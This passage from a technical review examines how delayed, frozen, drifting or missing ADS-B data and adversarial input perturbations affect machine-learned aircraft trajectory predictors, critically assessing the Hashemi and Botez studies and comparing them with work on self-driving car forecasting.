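This is almost a third of a 5-mile separation minimum. It does little harm in the study, which forecasts traffic flow, but it would matter in conflict detection. Airspace that holds 100 aircraft around the clock produces more than two million such records a day, so this rare case would occur a few times a day.

A message that arrives 12 seconds late causes the same 1.6-mile error but leaves no gap in the data to reveal it. If the aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the error stays the same throughout the forecast. When messages from two aircraft are both 12 seconds late, the distance between them is still right if one follows the other at the same speed, but 3.2 miles too large if they are flying towards each other. The error grows if the aircraft has started to turn. At this speed an airliner turns by about 1 degree per second, so the delayed track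 points 12 degrees away from the new heading, and after two minutes a straight-line forecast is more than 3 miles to one side.

Range checks cannot detect a delay, because every value was correct when the aircraft sent it. Comparing the timestamp with the current time works better, but ADS-B position messages do not contain the time of day, so ground equipment has to add it. If a central server adds the time only when it receives the message, a delayed position will appear current.

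Wrong timestamps can also distort speed. If an aircraft at 480 knots sends two reports four seconds apart and a faulty clock stamps them five seconds apart, a predictor that calculates speed from positions gets 384 knots. That speed passes the range check, but after 10 minutes the forecast is 16 nautical miles short. Comparing the calculated speed with the speed the aircraft broadcasts would reveal the error. FlowATC takes the time between reports as an input because real intervals vary widely. Petit and colleagues found a mean of 3.0 seconds and a standard deviation of 2.4 seconds. This input helps the model handle irregular reports, but it also lets timestamp errors directly affect the forecast.

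A frozen value stays the same while the aircraft keeps flying. If the reported altitude sticks at 30,000 feet during a climb of 2,000 feet per minute, the data look like level flight, and the model will probably predict that the aircraft stays level. After one minute, the reported altitude is wrong by 2,000 feet, twice the vertical separation minimum. A range check would miss the fault because 30,000 feet is an ordinary cruising altitude. Comparing the altitude with the reported climb rate would catch it, unless both values come from the same faulty unit. If the altitude freezes during level cruise, the reported value remains correct until the aircraft climbs or descends.

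A sudden jump in position affects a forecast mainly through speed. If the latest position is wrong by e along the track, and the predictor measures speed over a time Δ and projects it forward by a time T, the forecast error is

e · (1 + T/Δ)

A jump of 0.2 miles in reported position between reports four seconds apart adds 180 knots to the apparent speed. An aircraft flying at 480 knots then appears to fly at 660, which is still under the limit of 700, and the forecast two minutes ahead is wrong by 6.2 miles. Measuring speed over a full minute reduces the error to 0.6 miles. Random noise has the same effect on a smaller scale. Large jumps are easier to catch. A range check on latitude and longitude may accept a jump of 20 miles in four seconds, but a limit on the change between reports rejects it because it implies a speed of 18,000 knots.

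Slow drift passes both checks. If a navigation fault moves the reported position by 5 metres every second, each step is too small to notice, but after 10 minutes the position is wrong by 3 kilometres, again about 1.6 nautical miles. The drift also looks like up to 10 knots of extra speed, which the predictor projects forward. Only a comparison with an independent source, such as radar, reliably exposes it. (Deliberate interference with satellite navigation can produce the same pattern.)

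When identities are mismatched, accurate data may be assigned to the wrong aircraft. If software attaches the wrong flight plan to a track, the forecast starts in the right place but leads to the wrong destination. If two aircraft broadcast the same identity, their reports can be combined into one zigzag track. A limit on the change between reports would catch the zigzag if the aircraft are far apart, but no check on positions and speeds can detect the wrong flight plan until the aircraft deviates from that plan.

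These calculations assume straight-line extrapolation. A learned predictor could do better, for instance by giving little weight to a jump that does not fit the rest of the track. It could also do worse if its training data contained no frozen altitudes or faulty clocks, because training would not have taught it how to respond to them.

### Filtering

Many tracking systems pass position reports through a Kalman filter before anything else uses them. The filter predicts where the aircraft should be, compares this with the measured position and settles on a point in between. In one dimension,

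estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. With standard deviations of 60 metres for the prediction and 80 for the measurement, K is 0.36, so a measurement 100 metres from the prediction moves the estimate by 36 metres, which smooths out noise. The difference between prediction and measurement has an expected standard deviation of √(60² + 80²) = 100 metres. A common rule is to reject any measurement more than three times that distance from the prediction, here 300 metres.

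A jump of 2 kilometres fails this test. But a drift of 5 metres per second adds only 20 metres between reports four seconds apart, so the filter accepts each report and follows the drift. The resulting smooth track looks more trustworthy than the raw reports but is just as wrong.

A filter can also reject correct data. *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* (2026) notes that the motion model that best describes an aircraft can change abruptly between observations. If an airliner at 480 knots begins a turn just as reports stop for 12 seconds, it ends up about 310 metres from the straight-line prediction. A filter with a fixed limit of 300 metres from the prediction will discard the first correct report after the gap. Engineers can widen the limit as the gap lengthens, but the filter will then accept larger errors.

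### Filling gaps

Repeating the last state is the crudest way to fill a gap. Moving the aircraft forward at its last known speed would remove most of the 1.6-mile error in steady flight. When the reports on both sides of the gap are available, software can interpolate between them, but the result can still be badly wrong. For example, an aircraft flying at a steady 480 knots might disappear for two and a half minutes and reappear 16 miles away. It has flown 20 miles in that time, so it cannot have flown straight, and it may have been as much as 6 miles to one side of the straight line between the two reports. Linear interpolation would put it on that line at a steady 384 knots, and this track would pass every check described above. If the filled track enters the training data, the model is trained on a false path and speed.

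Learned gap-filling can follow a curve better. *3-D Emissions Mapping and Social Cost Estimation for US Domestic Aviation* (2026) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The researchers trained it on tracks they had damaged with continuous gaps, scattered missing points and false spikes. Scattered points are easier to restore by interpolation, so they tested the network on one continuous gap per flight, covering 5 to 20 per cent of the track, or 6 to 24 minutes of a two-hour flight. They did not report separate results for scattered points or spikes, so their test does not show how well the network handles false values.

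The network is meant to estimate emissions from completed flights, for which the track after the gap is available. A live predictor doesn't have that later track and can only extrapolate during a gap, so a good score for filling gaps in recorded flights is weak evidence of how well a model would predict live.

Long gaps are normal over oceans and remote areas because there are no ground receivers. *OpenSky Report 2025* (2025) fills some of them with ADS-C, a system in which an aircraft sends reports by satellite to particular air traffic units under a contract. It uses more than 720,000 of these messages, from 2,606 aircraft, to join ADS-B tracks that stopped at the edge of coverage. The two systems report at different rates, so a joined track can be based on far more frequent reports near land than in mid-ocean. A predictor that receives only the joined track has no information about which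 parts are based on sparse reports.

### Training with missing inputs

Engineers can also prepare the predictor itself for gaps by deleting some of its inputs during training. Let m be a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs remain, and m ⊙ X the observed track with the others set to zero. Training then looks for the function f that minimises

E‖Y − f(m ⊙ X, m)‖²

When some inputs are missing, the best predictor f returns the average of the future trajectories that fit the remaining inputs. This makes it tolerant of missing data as long as the gaps in service resemble those in training. A model trained on data with scattered points deleted may still fail when all data stop for a minute.

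The method has two weaknesses. Because a frozen or drifting value is not missing, m marks it as present and the model uses it. And if an aircraft leaves its usual route just as its reports stop, the averaged forecast will stay close to the usual route and look as complete as any other. Giving the user the length of the gap along with the forecast would at least show how much the forecast depends on recent data.

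Few studies measure how faulty inputs affect a forecast. Petit and colleagues report that FlowATC remains effective on thinned-out feeds after retraining on those feeds. This shows that the design suits a receiver that always updates slowly, but not what happens when a normal feed suddenly loses reports. Their test with shortened histories is closer to a real fault, though it covers only the loss of older data. The most direct figures on failures of particular inputs come from a study of a drone.

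### The 2023 autoencoder study

Three years after their 2020 article with Grigorie, Hashemi and Botez turned to accidental faults. In *A Novel Fault-Tolerant Air Traffic Management Methodology Using Autoencoder and P2P Blockchain*, Hashemi, Hashemi and colleagues (2023) tested an autoencoder on deficient GPS data. They used simulated flights of the UAS-S4 Ehécatl, a drone with a wingspan of 4.2 metres and a maximum take-off weight of 80 kilograms. The simulator produced 1,820 trajectories with 218,400 records, each consisting of latitude, longitude, altitude, heading, speed and time. It also added gusts, wind shear and turbulence, but these change the drone's actual motion and do not represent errors in measuring its position.

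The encoder E turns a record a into a shorter code, and the decoder D turns the code back into a full record. Training minimises the average of

‖a − D(E(a))‖²

The best version had four neurons in the encoder, three in the latent layer (the narrow middle of the network) and four in the decoder. The researchers state that they trained the network to predict future trajectories despite badly measured inputs, but the formula, as printed, rewards it for reproducing the current record and contains neither a future position nor a damaged input.

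They then made some inputs fail and compared the autoencoder with an LSTM (long short-term memory, a common recurrent network). The table gives prediction accuracy, including for autoencoders with wider and narrower latent layers.

| Failed inputs | LSTM | Autoencoder, 3 latent neurons | Autoencoder, 4 latent neurons | Autoencoder, 2 latent neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 98.7% | not given | not given |
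| Latitude | 91.6% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 43.3% |
| Latitude and heading | 83.2% | 95.3% | 94.9% | 39.2% |
| Latitude, altitude and speed | 58.7% | 91.2% | 90.8% | 32.6% |

With three failed inputs, the best autoencoder lost 7.5 percentage points and the LSTM lost about 41. A difference that large is probably real, but its cause is hard to tell. Hashemi and colleagues do not specify what value a failed input took, and a zero, the last good reading and a random number are very different faults. They also do not make clear whether the LSTM was trained with any failed inputs. If it wasn't, the comparison may show the benefit of that training more than the benefit of an autoencoder.

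The percentages cannot be converted into distances either, because the study does not define accuracy for a predicted position. The separate error rates do not clarify the definition, because they are not 100 per cent minus the accuracy. When only latitude fails, the best network has an accuracy of 98.1 per cent and an error rate of 3.3 per cent, and the network with two latent neurons has an accuracy of 43.3 per cent and an error rate of 17 per cent.

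### Three latent neurons and three missing inputs

Software can recover a missing value only if the remaining values determine it, meaning that any two possible flights with the same remaining values also have the same missing value. Hashemi and colleagues claim that a network with three latent neurons can still predict when three of its six inputs are missing, but the width of the latent layer cannot guarantee this.

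In the hardest case in the table, only longitude, heading and time remain. Two drones flying east on parallel courses a kilometre apart can have the same longitude and heading at the same moment, so a network of any size could not tell them apart from those three values. The missing latitude could be recovered if all the flights followed one known corridor, because each longitude would then correspond to one latitude. The study does assume that aircraft keep to corridors, which may explain much of the 91.2 per cent. Earlier records would also help, since the last good latitude limits where the drone can be a few seconds later.

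The study's results are also evidence against a rule based on latent neurons. If a network needed at least as many working inputs as latent neurons, the one with four latent neurons should have failed badly in the last row, where only three inputs remained, but its accuracy was 90.8 per cent. The network with two latent neurons still had five inputs when only latitude was missing, yet its accuracy was 43.3 per cent. Hashemi and colleagues attribute that network's poor results to the lost inputs, but it seems more likely that two numbers are too few to describe a flight record even when nothing has failed. Testing the network with all six inputs working would settle the matter, but the study does not report such a test.

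The study also reports few combinations of failed inputs. Of the possible ways to lose inputs from a set of six, it reports one of the six single losses, one of the 15 pairs and one of the 20 sets of three. In every reported case, longitude still works when latitude has failed. A satellite receiver calculates the two together, so a real fault would often disable both.

Wrong inputs are harder to tolerate than missing ones, because the software first has to find them. Suppose, as an ideal case, that any three of the six values determine the rest. The software can then recover up to three missing values, but it can correct only one wrong value if the location of the error is unknown. Two different valid records share at most two values, so they differ in at least four places. If one value is wrong, the received record differs from the true one in one place and from any other valid record in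 at least three, so the software can find and correct the fault. If two values are wrong, the received record may differ in two places from both the true record and another valid one, and the software cannot determine which is true.

### Blockchain and false measurements

The study combines the autoencoder with a blockchain, a shared record in which each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that any change to an old entry can be detected. The researchers divide the airspace into cubes and aim to keep any two aircraft from being in the same cube at once. Each drone predicts its own path and submits it to a private chain built on the Ethereum platform. A smart contract, a program that runs on the chain, adds the next block only if the submitted paths do not conflict.

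Hashemi and colleagues simulated 120 drones under this scheme and under a simpler agreement protocol without a blockchain. Some runs included attacks, including Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many participants. Without attacks, the smart contract had a slightly higher error rate than the simpler protocol (8.7 per cent against 5.3), but under attack its rate was much lower (18.6 per cent against 83.2). Splitting the area into four districts, each handling its own traffic, lowered the smart contract's rates to 7.7 per cent without attacks and 15.4 per cent with them. In another simulation, with 100 drones, the average probability of conflict among three of them was 26.7 per cent with the blockchain and 33.1 per cent with the simpler protocol. Both figures are far too high for real traffic. The researchers did not report an allocation test with failed GPS inputs, so the study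 does not show whether the autoencoder's fault tolerance makes use of the airspace safer.

A blockchain can protect a record that the participants have agreed on, but it cannot correct a false measurement. Suppose a drone's receiver places it 300 metres east of its real position, and the drone submits a path predicted from there. No other drone's path crosses the submitted one, so the smart contract approves it and the chain preserves it. The drone then flies through cubes of airspace that the contract may have assigned to another participant. A participant with its own measurement of the drone's position could object, but then the second sensor would have caught the fault, and an ordinary database could have recorded the objection just as well.

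### The group's other studies

The group's second study of 2023, *Aircraft Trajectory Prediction Enhanced through Resilient Generative Adversarial Networks Secured by Blockchain* (Hashemi, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023), uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial tracks and another tries to tell them from real ones. The study again used 1,820 simulated UAS-S4 flights. It tested the model only against adversarial samples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause large errors, and included no missing, frozen or noisy data. The main measure is the fooling rate, the share of these samples that push the output past a chosen error threshold. When the attacker had full access to the model, the rate after five rounds was 61.3 per cent, slightly worse than the 59.9 per cent for an LSTM. Without that access, the rate was 4.8 per cent, or 2.8 per cent with a blockchain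 added. An LSTM retrained on adversarial samples had a rate of 9.8 per cent.

The blockchain in this study stores accepted predictions and refuses a new one that exceeds a threshold set by the stored trajectories. The threshold would work the same way with an ordinary database. Like any limit on change, it can let slow drift through and may reject a sudden real manoeuvre. Waiting for confirmation also delays the data. The probability of a successful confirmation was 64.7 per cent after one block and passed 99.1 per cent only at the sixth, so Hashemi and colleagues judged six blocks necessary. If each block took two seconds, a drone at its top speed of 135 knots would fly more than 800 metres before confirmation.

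In two 2024 studies, researchers from the same laboratory claim tolerance of accidental faults without testing it. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Using Random Forest Methodology Application to UAS-S4 Ehécatl* (2024) averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers argue that this method handles noise and missing values better than neural networks, but they dealt with missing values, outliers and noise before training and measured accuracy on the cleaned data. On average, the forest's percentage error was 0.23 points lower than an LSTM's for predictions one to two minutes ahead, and 0.31 points higher for predictions four to five minutes ahead. The researchers equate an error of 1 per cent with at most 1.4 metres, but their formula divides each error by the actual value of the coordinate, so the result depends on where the coordinates start. At a latitude of 45 degrees, a 1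 per cent error in latitude would be 27 nautical miles.

The other 2024 model, a bidirectional LSTM, reads each track both forwards and backwards. In *Bidirectional Long Short-Term Memory Development for Aircraft Trajectory Prediction*, Hashemi, Botez and Ghazi (2024) argue that the second reading adds redundancy, which protects against noise and gaps. But both readings use the same reports, so a false position affects both. The study measures only how error grows with look-ahead time. The bidirectional model's error was 0.65 per cent at one minute and 2.53 per cent at ten, compared with 0.71 and 2.46 per cent for the group's autoencoder. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the model needs a complete sequence, which may not be available when live reports are missing or late.

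## Small deliberate changes to the input

Random noise pushes a forecast in no particular direction, so some of its effects cancel out. An attacker can choose every change so that the effects add up. The resulting input, called an adversarial sample, looks almost the same as the original but leads to a badly wrong output.

The most detailed evidence for aircraft comes from the 2020 article that called learned predictors "not completely fault-tolerant". In its tests, the attacks fooled all six models every time, but the article omits the units needed to judge how small the changes were. Studies of road vehicles report such details more carefully.

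### What counts as an adversarial sample

Research on adversarial samples began with image recognition, where a small change to a picture makes a model choose the wrong label. A trajectory predictor outputs numbers, so it has no label to get wrong, and researchers set a threshold instead. For a predictor f and an input x, the altered input x′ is an adversarial sample if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≥ δ

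The double bars stand for the size of a difference. ε is the largest change allowed in the input, and δ is the smallest shift in the forecast that counts as a success for the attacker.

Any useful predictor responds to its input, so it has adversarial samples if ε is large enough or δ is small enough. A fooling rate therefore means little without both values. The definition also compares the new forecast with the original forecast, not with the aircraft's actual path, so an altered input that counts as adversarial might even improve a poor forecast.

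### The gradient formula

The fast gradient sign method is the textbook way to construct such a sample:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the model's loss, which measures how far its output is from the recorded outcome y. θ is the set of model parameters, which stay fixed. The gradient ∇ₓJ contains one slope for each input, which is how quickly the loss rises as that input rises. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, as +1 or −1. The formula therefore moves every input by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever makes the forecast worse.

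Suppose a model has five inputs with slopes of 2, −0.5, 0.1, −3 and 0.4, and ε is 0.01. The loss then rises by about

0.01 × (2 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 3 + 0.4) = 0.06

If the direction of each change were random instead, the effects would average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.037. The deliberate change does about 1.6 times the typical damage of a random change of the same size.

For a model that is roughly linear over such small changes, that ratio can't exceed the square root of the number of inputs, which is 2.2 for five inputs. FlowATC takes 43 reports of six numbers each, or 258 inputs, so its limit is 16. An attacker therefore has more to gain from a model with a long input. If a model with only five inputs fails badly under attack, it probably also copes badly with random noise of the same size, unless its response is strongly nonlinear.

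The formula needs a small adjustment for regression. If J is the squared error and the forecast is exactly right, all the slopes are zero and the formula leaves the input unchanged. The 2020 article avoids this by measuring the loss against a value outside a chosen band around the recorded value.

### The 2020 experiments

Hashemi, Botez and Grigorie (2020), in *New Reliability Studies of Data-Driven Aircraft Trajectory Prediction*, used records of 1,676 flights by fixed-wing aircraft on a specific route. From the five values in a single record, their models predict a later latitude, longitude, altitude and time. The researchers compared six types:

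- logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve
- support vector regression, which fits a function that may miss the data by a set tolerance
- a plain deep neural network
- a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the input
- a recurrent network
- an LSTM

They divided the data into ten parts and used each part in turn for testing. They then made an altered version of every record, starting from limits of 0.01 for ε and 100 for δ. The table gives the mean final values. The fooling rate was 100 per cent for all six models.

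| Model | Mean ε | Mean δ | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0103 | 59 | 0.784 |
| Support vector regression | 0.0174 | 126 | 0.843 |
| Plain deep network | 0.0139 | 207 | 0.732 |
| Convolutional network | 0.0165 | 67 | 0.879 |
| Recurrent network | 0.0237 | 106 | 0.910 |
| LSTM | 0.0142 | 92 | 0.881 |

These figures don't fit a fixed threshold. A mean shift of 59 for logistic regression means that at least some of its samples shifted the forecast by less than 100, and the same is true of the convolutional network and the LSTM. A fooling rate of 100 per cent for these models therefore requires a threshold below 100. Hashemi and colleagues say there is no general rule for setting ε and δ and that they found the values by experiment, so the threshold may have differed between models. A rate of 100 per cent is much less informative if the researchers adjusted the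 threshold to what the attack could achieve.

The confidence score is just as hard to interpret. The researchers conclude that the recurrent network made its wrong predictions with the highest confidence. But a model that outputs four numbers has no built-in measure of confidence, and the researchers do not explain how they calculated one.

It is also unclear how they made the altered records. They attribute the 100 per cent result to the gradient method, but earlier they describe the procedure as a random change kept close to the original. If random changes alone fooled every model, the models would be oversensitive to noise in general. They could check this by adding random noise of the same size and counting how often the forecast moves by δ, but they report no such count.

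The experiments also did not include an attack on a physics-based predictor for comparison. As the previous section showed, a simple straight-line forecast can greatly magnify a small jump in position, so it might have a high fooling rate too. The experiments therefore cannot show that only learned predictors have this weakness.

### Transfer from one model to another

Hashemi and colleagues also tested transferability, which is whether an attack made for one model misleads others, by feeding each model's samples to the other five. The success rate ranged from 78.36 per cent (logistic regression to support vector regression) to 98.26 per cent (recurrent network to LSTM). Averaging their figures for each model gives the following percentages.

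| Model | Success of its samples against the other five | Success of the others' samples against it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| Support vector regression | 86.9 | 86.6 |
| Plain deep network | 93.4 | 88.1 |
| Convolutional network | 90.4 | 94.2 |
| Recurrent network | 95.3 | 90.3 |
| LSTM | 86.6 | 93.4 |

The researchers conclude that the older, simpler methods resisted attack better than the deep networks. The last column gives some support for this, but the two simplest models still failed on about 87 per cent of transferred samples. The samples made for the recurrent network transferred best, but they also had the largest mean ε, so their success may be due as much to the size of the changes as to the model they came from.

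In a second test, the researchers used their adapted gradient formula to make samples for the four neural networks. The transfer rates were similar, from 78.25 to 93.37 per cent.

High transfer is unsurprising here because all six models learned from the same records, with the same inputs and outputs, so their slopes probably often point the same way. With five inputs, the gradient formula can produce only 2⁵, or 32, patterns of increases and decreases. If two models have the same pattern for a given record, the formula gives both exactly the same altered record. With 258 inputs, there are far more possible patterns, so it is uncertain whether transfer rates would be this high for a predictor that reads a whole track. Any substantial transfer is still a problem for a system that relies on a second learned model as a backup.

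### The missing units

The 2020 article does not explain how the researchers scaled the inputs or what units δ has. This is the most important gap, because the argument depends on the changes being small.

Engineers usually rescale inputs before training, often by dividing each by its range. If latitude in the data spans 10 degrees, a change of 0.01 in the scaled value is 0.1 degrees, or 6 nautical miles, which is more than a common separation minimum of 5 miles. A change of 0.0237, the recurrent network's mean ε, is 14 miles. If the researchers left latitude in degrees, a change of 0.01 is 0.6 miles. The uncertainty is even greater for altitude, where a change of 0.01 is 400 feet on a scale of 40,000 feet but about an eighth of an inch in unscaled feet.

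The threshold δ has the same problem, and it combines four different quantities. A shift of 100 could be 100 feet of altitude, a tenth of the usual vertical separation minimum, or 100 seconds, in which an aircraft at 450 knots covers 12.5 nautical miles. The outputs of a standard logistic function lie between 0 and 1, so a mean shift of 59 for logistic regression makes sense only if the researchers first converted the outputs to another unit, and they do not specify one.

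Without units, nobody can tell a fault in the model from a correct response to different data. If an aircraft's reported position moves by 6 miles, a sound predictor should move its forecast by about 6 miles. If its reported speed rises by 5 knots, the forecast for 10 minutes ahead should move by 0.8 miles. The model's error is only the amount by which its forecast moves further than the aircraft's actual path would have moved with the same change. The article does not measure this excess.

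### Tracks that an aircraft could fly

The 2020 models take one record at a time, so the attack did not have to keep successive records consistent. In a real feed, altered records would arrive every few seconds. If an attacker shifted positions alternately forward and back, the apparent speed would jump, and comparing it with the reported speed would reveal the attack. To keep the discrepancy below 10 knots with reports four seconds apart, the attacker could shift each position by at most about 10 metres either way. A steady offset or a slow drift could be much larger without attracting attention.

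The experiments did not limit the altered records to movements an aircraft can make. In the published reviews of the article, which was submitted as *Reliability New Studies of Data-driven-based Aircraft Trajectory Prediction*, one reviewer asked for at least a simple equation of the aircraft's motion and a clearer link to real avoidance manoeuvres. The researchers replied that their method needs no model of aircraft dynamics, which they called a remarkable advantage. This is an advantage when building a predictor, but it weakens the attack tests because such a model could have ruled out impossible records.

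The same reviewer asked which aircraft or ground system the work was meant to improve. The reply included a promise to examine collision avoidance in encounters between aircraft in the next stage of Hashemi's doctoral work. The other two studies in the finished thesis are about controlling and modelling a drone.

### What an attacker would need to know

An attacker needs the model's parameters to use the gradient formula directly. Researchers call this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see only the model's inputs and outputs, or has no access at all. An air traffic organisation would not normally publish the parameters of a predictor in service, so the 100 per cent figure applies to an unusually well-informed attacker.

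Transfer weakens that protection, since samples made for one model may work on another. But the transfer tests in the 2020 article made the attack easier, because the models shared their training records and output format, and an outsider would have to guess both. In the group's 2023 study of simulated drone flights, described in the previous section, the fooling rate was 61.3 per cent with full access to the model and 4.8 per cent without it. That study used a different model and different data, so it does not settle how well an outsider's attack would work on the 2020 models, but it shows that the fooling rate can depend heavily on the attacker's access.

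An attacker would also need a way to change the data before it reaches the predictor, and that depends on the surrounding systems.

### A detector based on neighbouring records

Hashemi and colleagues tested whether software could recognise adversarial samples. They used local intrinsic dimensionality, a score based on how far an input is from its nearest neighbours in a set of data. The usual formula is

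LID(x) = −[(1/k) · Σ log(dᵢ/dₖ)]⁻¹

Here dᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour, k is the number of neighbours, and the sum runs over all k. The score estimates the number of independent directions in which the data spread out around x. With many neighbours, it is about 1 for points along a line and about 2 for points across a flat surface.

Records from flights on one route should lie close to a few such directions, because position, height and speed tend to change together. If an attack pushes a record away from all the others, its nearest neighbours are all roughly the same distance away. The ratios dᵢ/dₖ are close to 1, so their logarithms are close to zero and the score is high.

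The researchers compared original records, records with random noise and adversarial samples. In their plots, the noisy records scored about the same as the originals, but the adversarial samples scored higher. They then used the score to train a logistic regression to separate the adversarial samples from the other two groups. Its accuracy on test data was between 84.27 and 87.75 per cent, depending on the training set-up. They took this as proof that adversarial samples differ fundamentally from noise.

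However, the comparison does not use random noise and deliberate changes of equal size, as a fair one would. The noise had means of up to 1 and standard deviations of up to 0.75, while the deliberate changes averaged 0.01 to 0.02. If both are on the same scale, the noise was dozens of times larger. Large random changes should also push records away from their neighbours, so it is strange that they left the score unchanged. The stated range for the standard deviation includes negative values, which are impossible, so the description may contain a mistake.

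Even if the reported accuracy is correct, it is too low for a live feed. If the detector misclassifies 14 per cent of both genuine and altered records, it would wrongly flag about 300,000 records a day in the previous section's example of airspace with 100 aircraft. Combining the scores of successive records might reduce that number, but the researchers did not try it.

They also did not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it and chooses changes that keep the score low. This is a realistic concern because other researchers have found that learned detectors of abnormal ADS-B data are themselves vulnerable to adversarial samples.

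### Retraining on altered records

The most common defence is adversarial retraining, in which engineers add altered records to the training data together with the correct outcomes. The training loss becomes a weighted mixture of the form

c · J(x, y) + (1 − c) · J(x′, y)

where c sets how much weight the genuine records get. Hashemi tried values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for each of the six models. The table gives the range of results across the three values.

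| Model | Fooling rate after retraining | Regression accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.3–86.5% | 64.9–69.0% |
| Support vector regression | 75.8–77.4% | 52.9–57.1% |
| Plain deep network | 79.5–80.4% | 61.6–64.2% |
| Convolutional network | 81.1–82.0% | 57.2–60.8% |
| Recurrent network | 78.4–80.6% | 58.1–59.7% |
| LSTM | 73.2–79.1% | 59.5–61.5% |

At best, 73 per cent of the altered records still fooled the model. The choice of c made little difference. The thesis does not report the models' accuracy before retraining, so the effect of the defence on accuracy is unknown. Nor does it define accuracy for a forecast made of continuous values. It is unclear whether the final fooling rates come from samples made for the retrained models or for the old ones. Samples made for the retrained models would probably fool them more often.

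The abstract of the thesis nevertheless claims that the retrained models showed "excellent performance against adversarial attacks" and still predicted accurately. The table supports neither claim. The chapter itself concludes that retraining raised the models' error rates, and calls this a security issue in its own right.

The chapter reprints the 2020 article, which already contains a retraining table for the same three values of c and reaches the same conclusion about higher error rates. The optimistic wording in the thesis abstract is therefore not based on a later, better experiment on these six models.

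### Results from road vehicles

Self-driving cars forecast what nearby vehicles will do over the next few seconds, and researchers have studied attacks on these predictors in more detail than attacks on aircraft predictors. In an early study, *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that small changes to a vehicle's past track raised the prediction error by around 150 per cent. Smoothing the tracks and adding altered ones to the training data cut the error under attack by 28 per cent.

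Later the same year, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, got much better results from retraining. They stated ε in metres and limited it to 1 metre because that is the most a standard car can deviate without moving into another lane. The table shows one model's average position error in metres, counting only the best of five predicted paths. They trained separate versions of the model for attacks of up to 0.5 metres and up to 1 metre.

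| Training method | Unaltered tracks (0.5 m version) | Under attack, 0.5 m | Unaltered tracks (1 m version) | Under attack, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.86 | 5.09 | 1.86 | 8.57 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 | 2.56 | 6.81 |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 1.91 | 2.73 | 1.95 | 2.86 |

With input changes of up to 0.5 metres, the method cut the error under attack by 46 per cent and raised the error on unaltered tracks by about 3 per cent. Plain adversarial training cut the error under attack by only 25 per cent and raised the error on unaltered tracks by 35 per cent.

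Cao and colleagues give several reasons why the plain method performs poorly. Many modern predictors draw random numbers to produce a range of possible paths, and this randomness blurs the gradient, so training uses weaker attacks than it should. They therefore replace the random draw with the most likely value when making the altered tracks. Training is also unstable because the altered tracks keep changing as the model changes. To stabilise it, they train on unaltered tracks at the same time and penalise the model if a small change to a track greatly alters the model's internal summary of it. Finally, they use a model of vehicle motion to generate additional realistic tracks.

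They then connected the predictor to a program that plans the car's own movements. Under attack, the ordinary predictor led to 10 collisions and the retrained one to none. Ten cases are too few to establish a rate, but the test measured collisions as well as prediction error, and the aviation studies have no comparable test.

These results suggest that the failure of retraining in the 2020 article was due more to the plain method than to a weakness of retraining in general. They do not show that the better method would work for those six models, because it also depends on a long enough track and a realistic model of motion.

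The attacks have improved too. In *DTP-Attack*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can see only the model's responses, not its parameters or gradients. They tested two predictors on 100 scenarios from each of two collections of recorded road traffic, with at most 1,000 queries per scenario. One aim was to make a vehicle appear to be turning, changing lane or changing speed when it was not. This worked in 76 to 81 per cent of cases for models without map data and in 41 per cent for a model with a map. The other aim was to make the forecast less accurate, and average errors rose by factors of 1.9 to 4.2.

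On the same traffic dataset, attacks raised the predictor's average error from 3.84 to 8.15 metres without a map and from 1.99 to 4.05 metres with one. The map made the forecasts more accurate overall, but the error roughly doubled in both cases, so the map did not make them proportionally less sensitive to attack.

Li and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the altered track also satisfied a model of vehicle dynamics. They report changes of at most 0.45 metres, but call this figure a mean squared error, which would normally be in square metres. If it is in square metres, the typical change was up to 0.67 metres. Both figures are averages, so individual points may have moved further.

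Attacks transfer less uniformly between road models than the 2020 aviation figures suggest. *STEP* (2025) compares four predictors and finds that attacks made for one often work about as well on another. But one of the four, ADAPT, stayed close to its normal accuracy on tracks altered to attack other models, especially if no point moved by more than half a metre. Its forecasts sometimes improved, possibly because the attack procedure smoothed the tracks to keep them realistic. Larger and more varied training data also seemed to help, but did not explain all of the differences.

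Accuracy on ordinary data doesn't predict resistance to attack. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), three kinds of model had similarly low errors on recorded traffic at road intersections but differed in their sensitivity to deliberate changes to the input.

### What carries over to aircraft

The numbers from road vehicles don't apply directly to aircraft. In one of Li and colleagues' two traffic datasets, the predictors used two seconds of track to forecast the next six. FlowATC uses about two minutes of track to forecast about the next two minutes. A false sideways shift of 2 metres matters on a road with lanes less than 4 metres wide, but is negligible next to a separation minimum of 5 nautical miles. An airliner at 450 knots covers 0.45 metres in two thousandths of a second, so timing errors alone can easily produce a change of that size.

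The proportional increases are more useful as a rough guide. In Li and colleagues' tests, the error at the last forecast point rose by factors of 1.8 to 3.9. If the same factors applied to a single FlowATC forecast, its average error at the end of two minutes would rise from 2,157 metres to between about 3,900 and 8,400 metres, or 2.1 to 4.5 nautical miles. An increase of that size would matter in conflict detection. FlowATC's real response to such an attack could be much better or worse than this calculation suggests.

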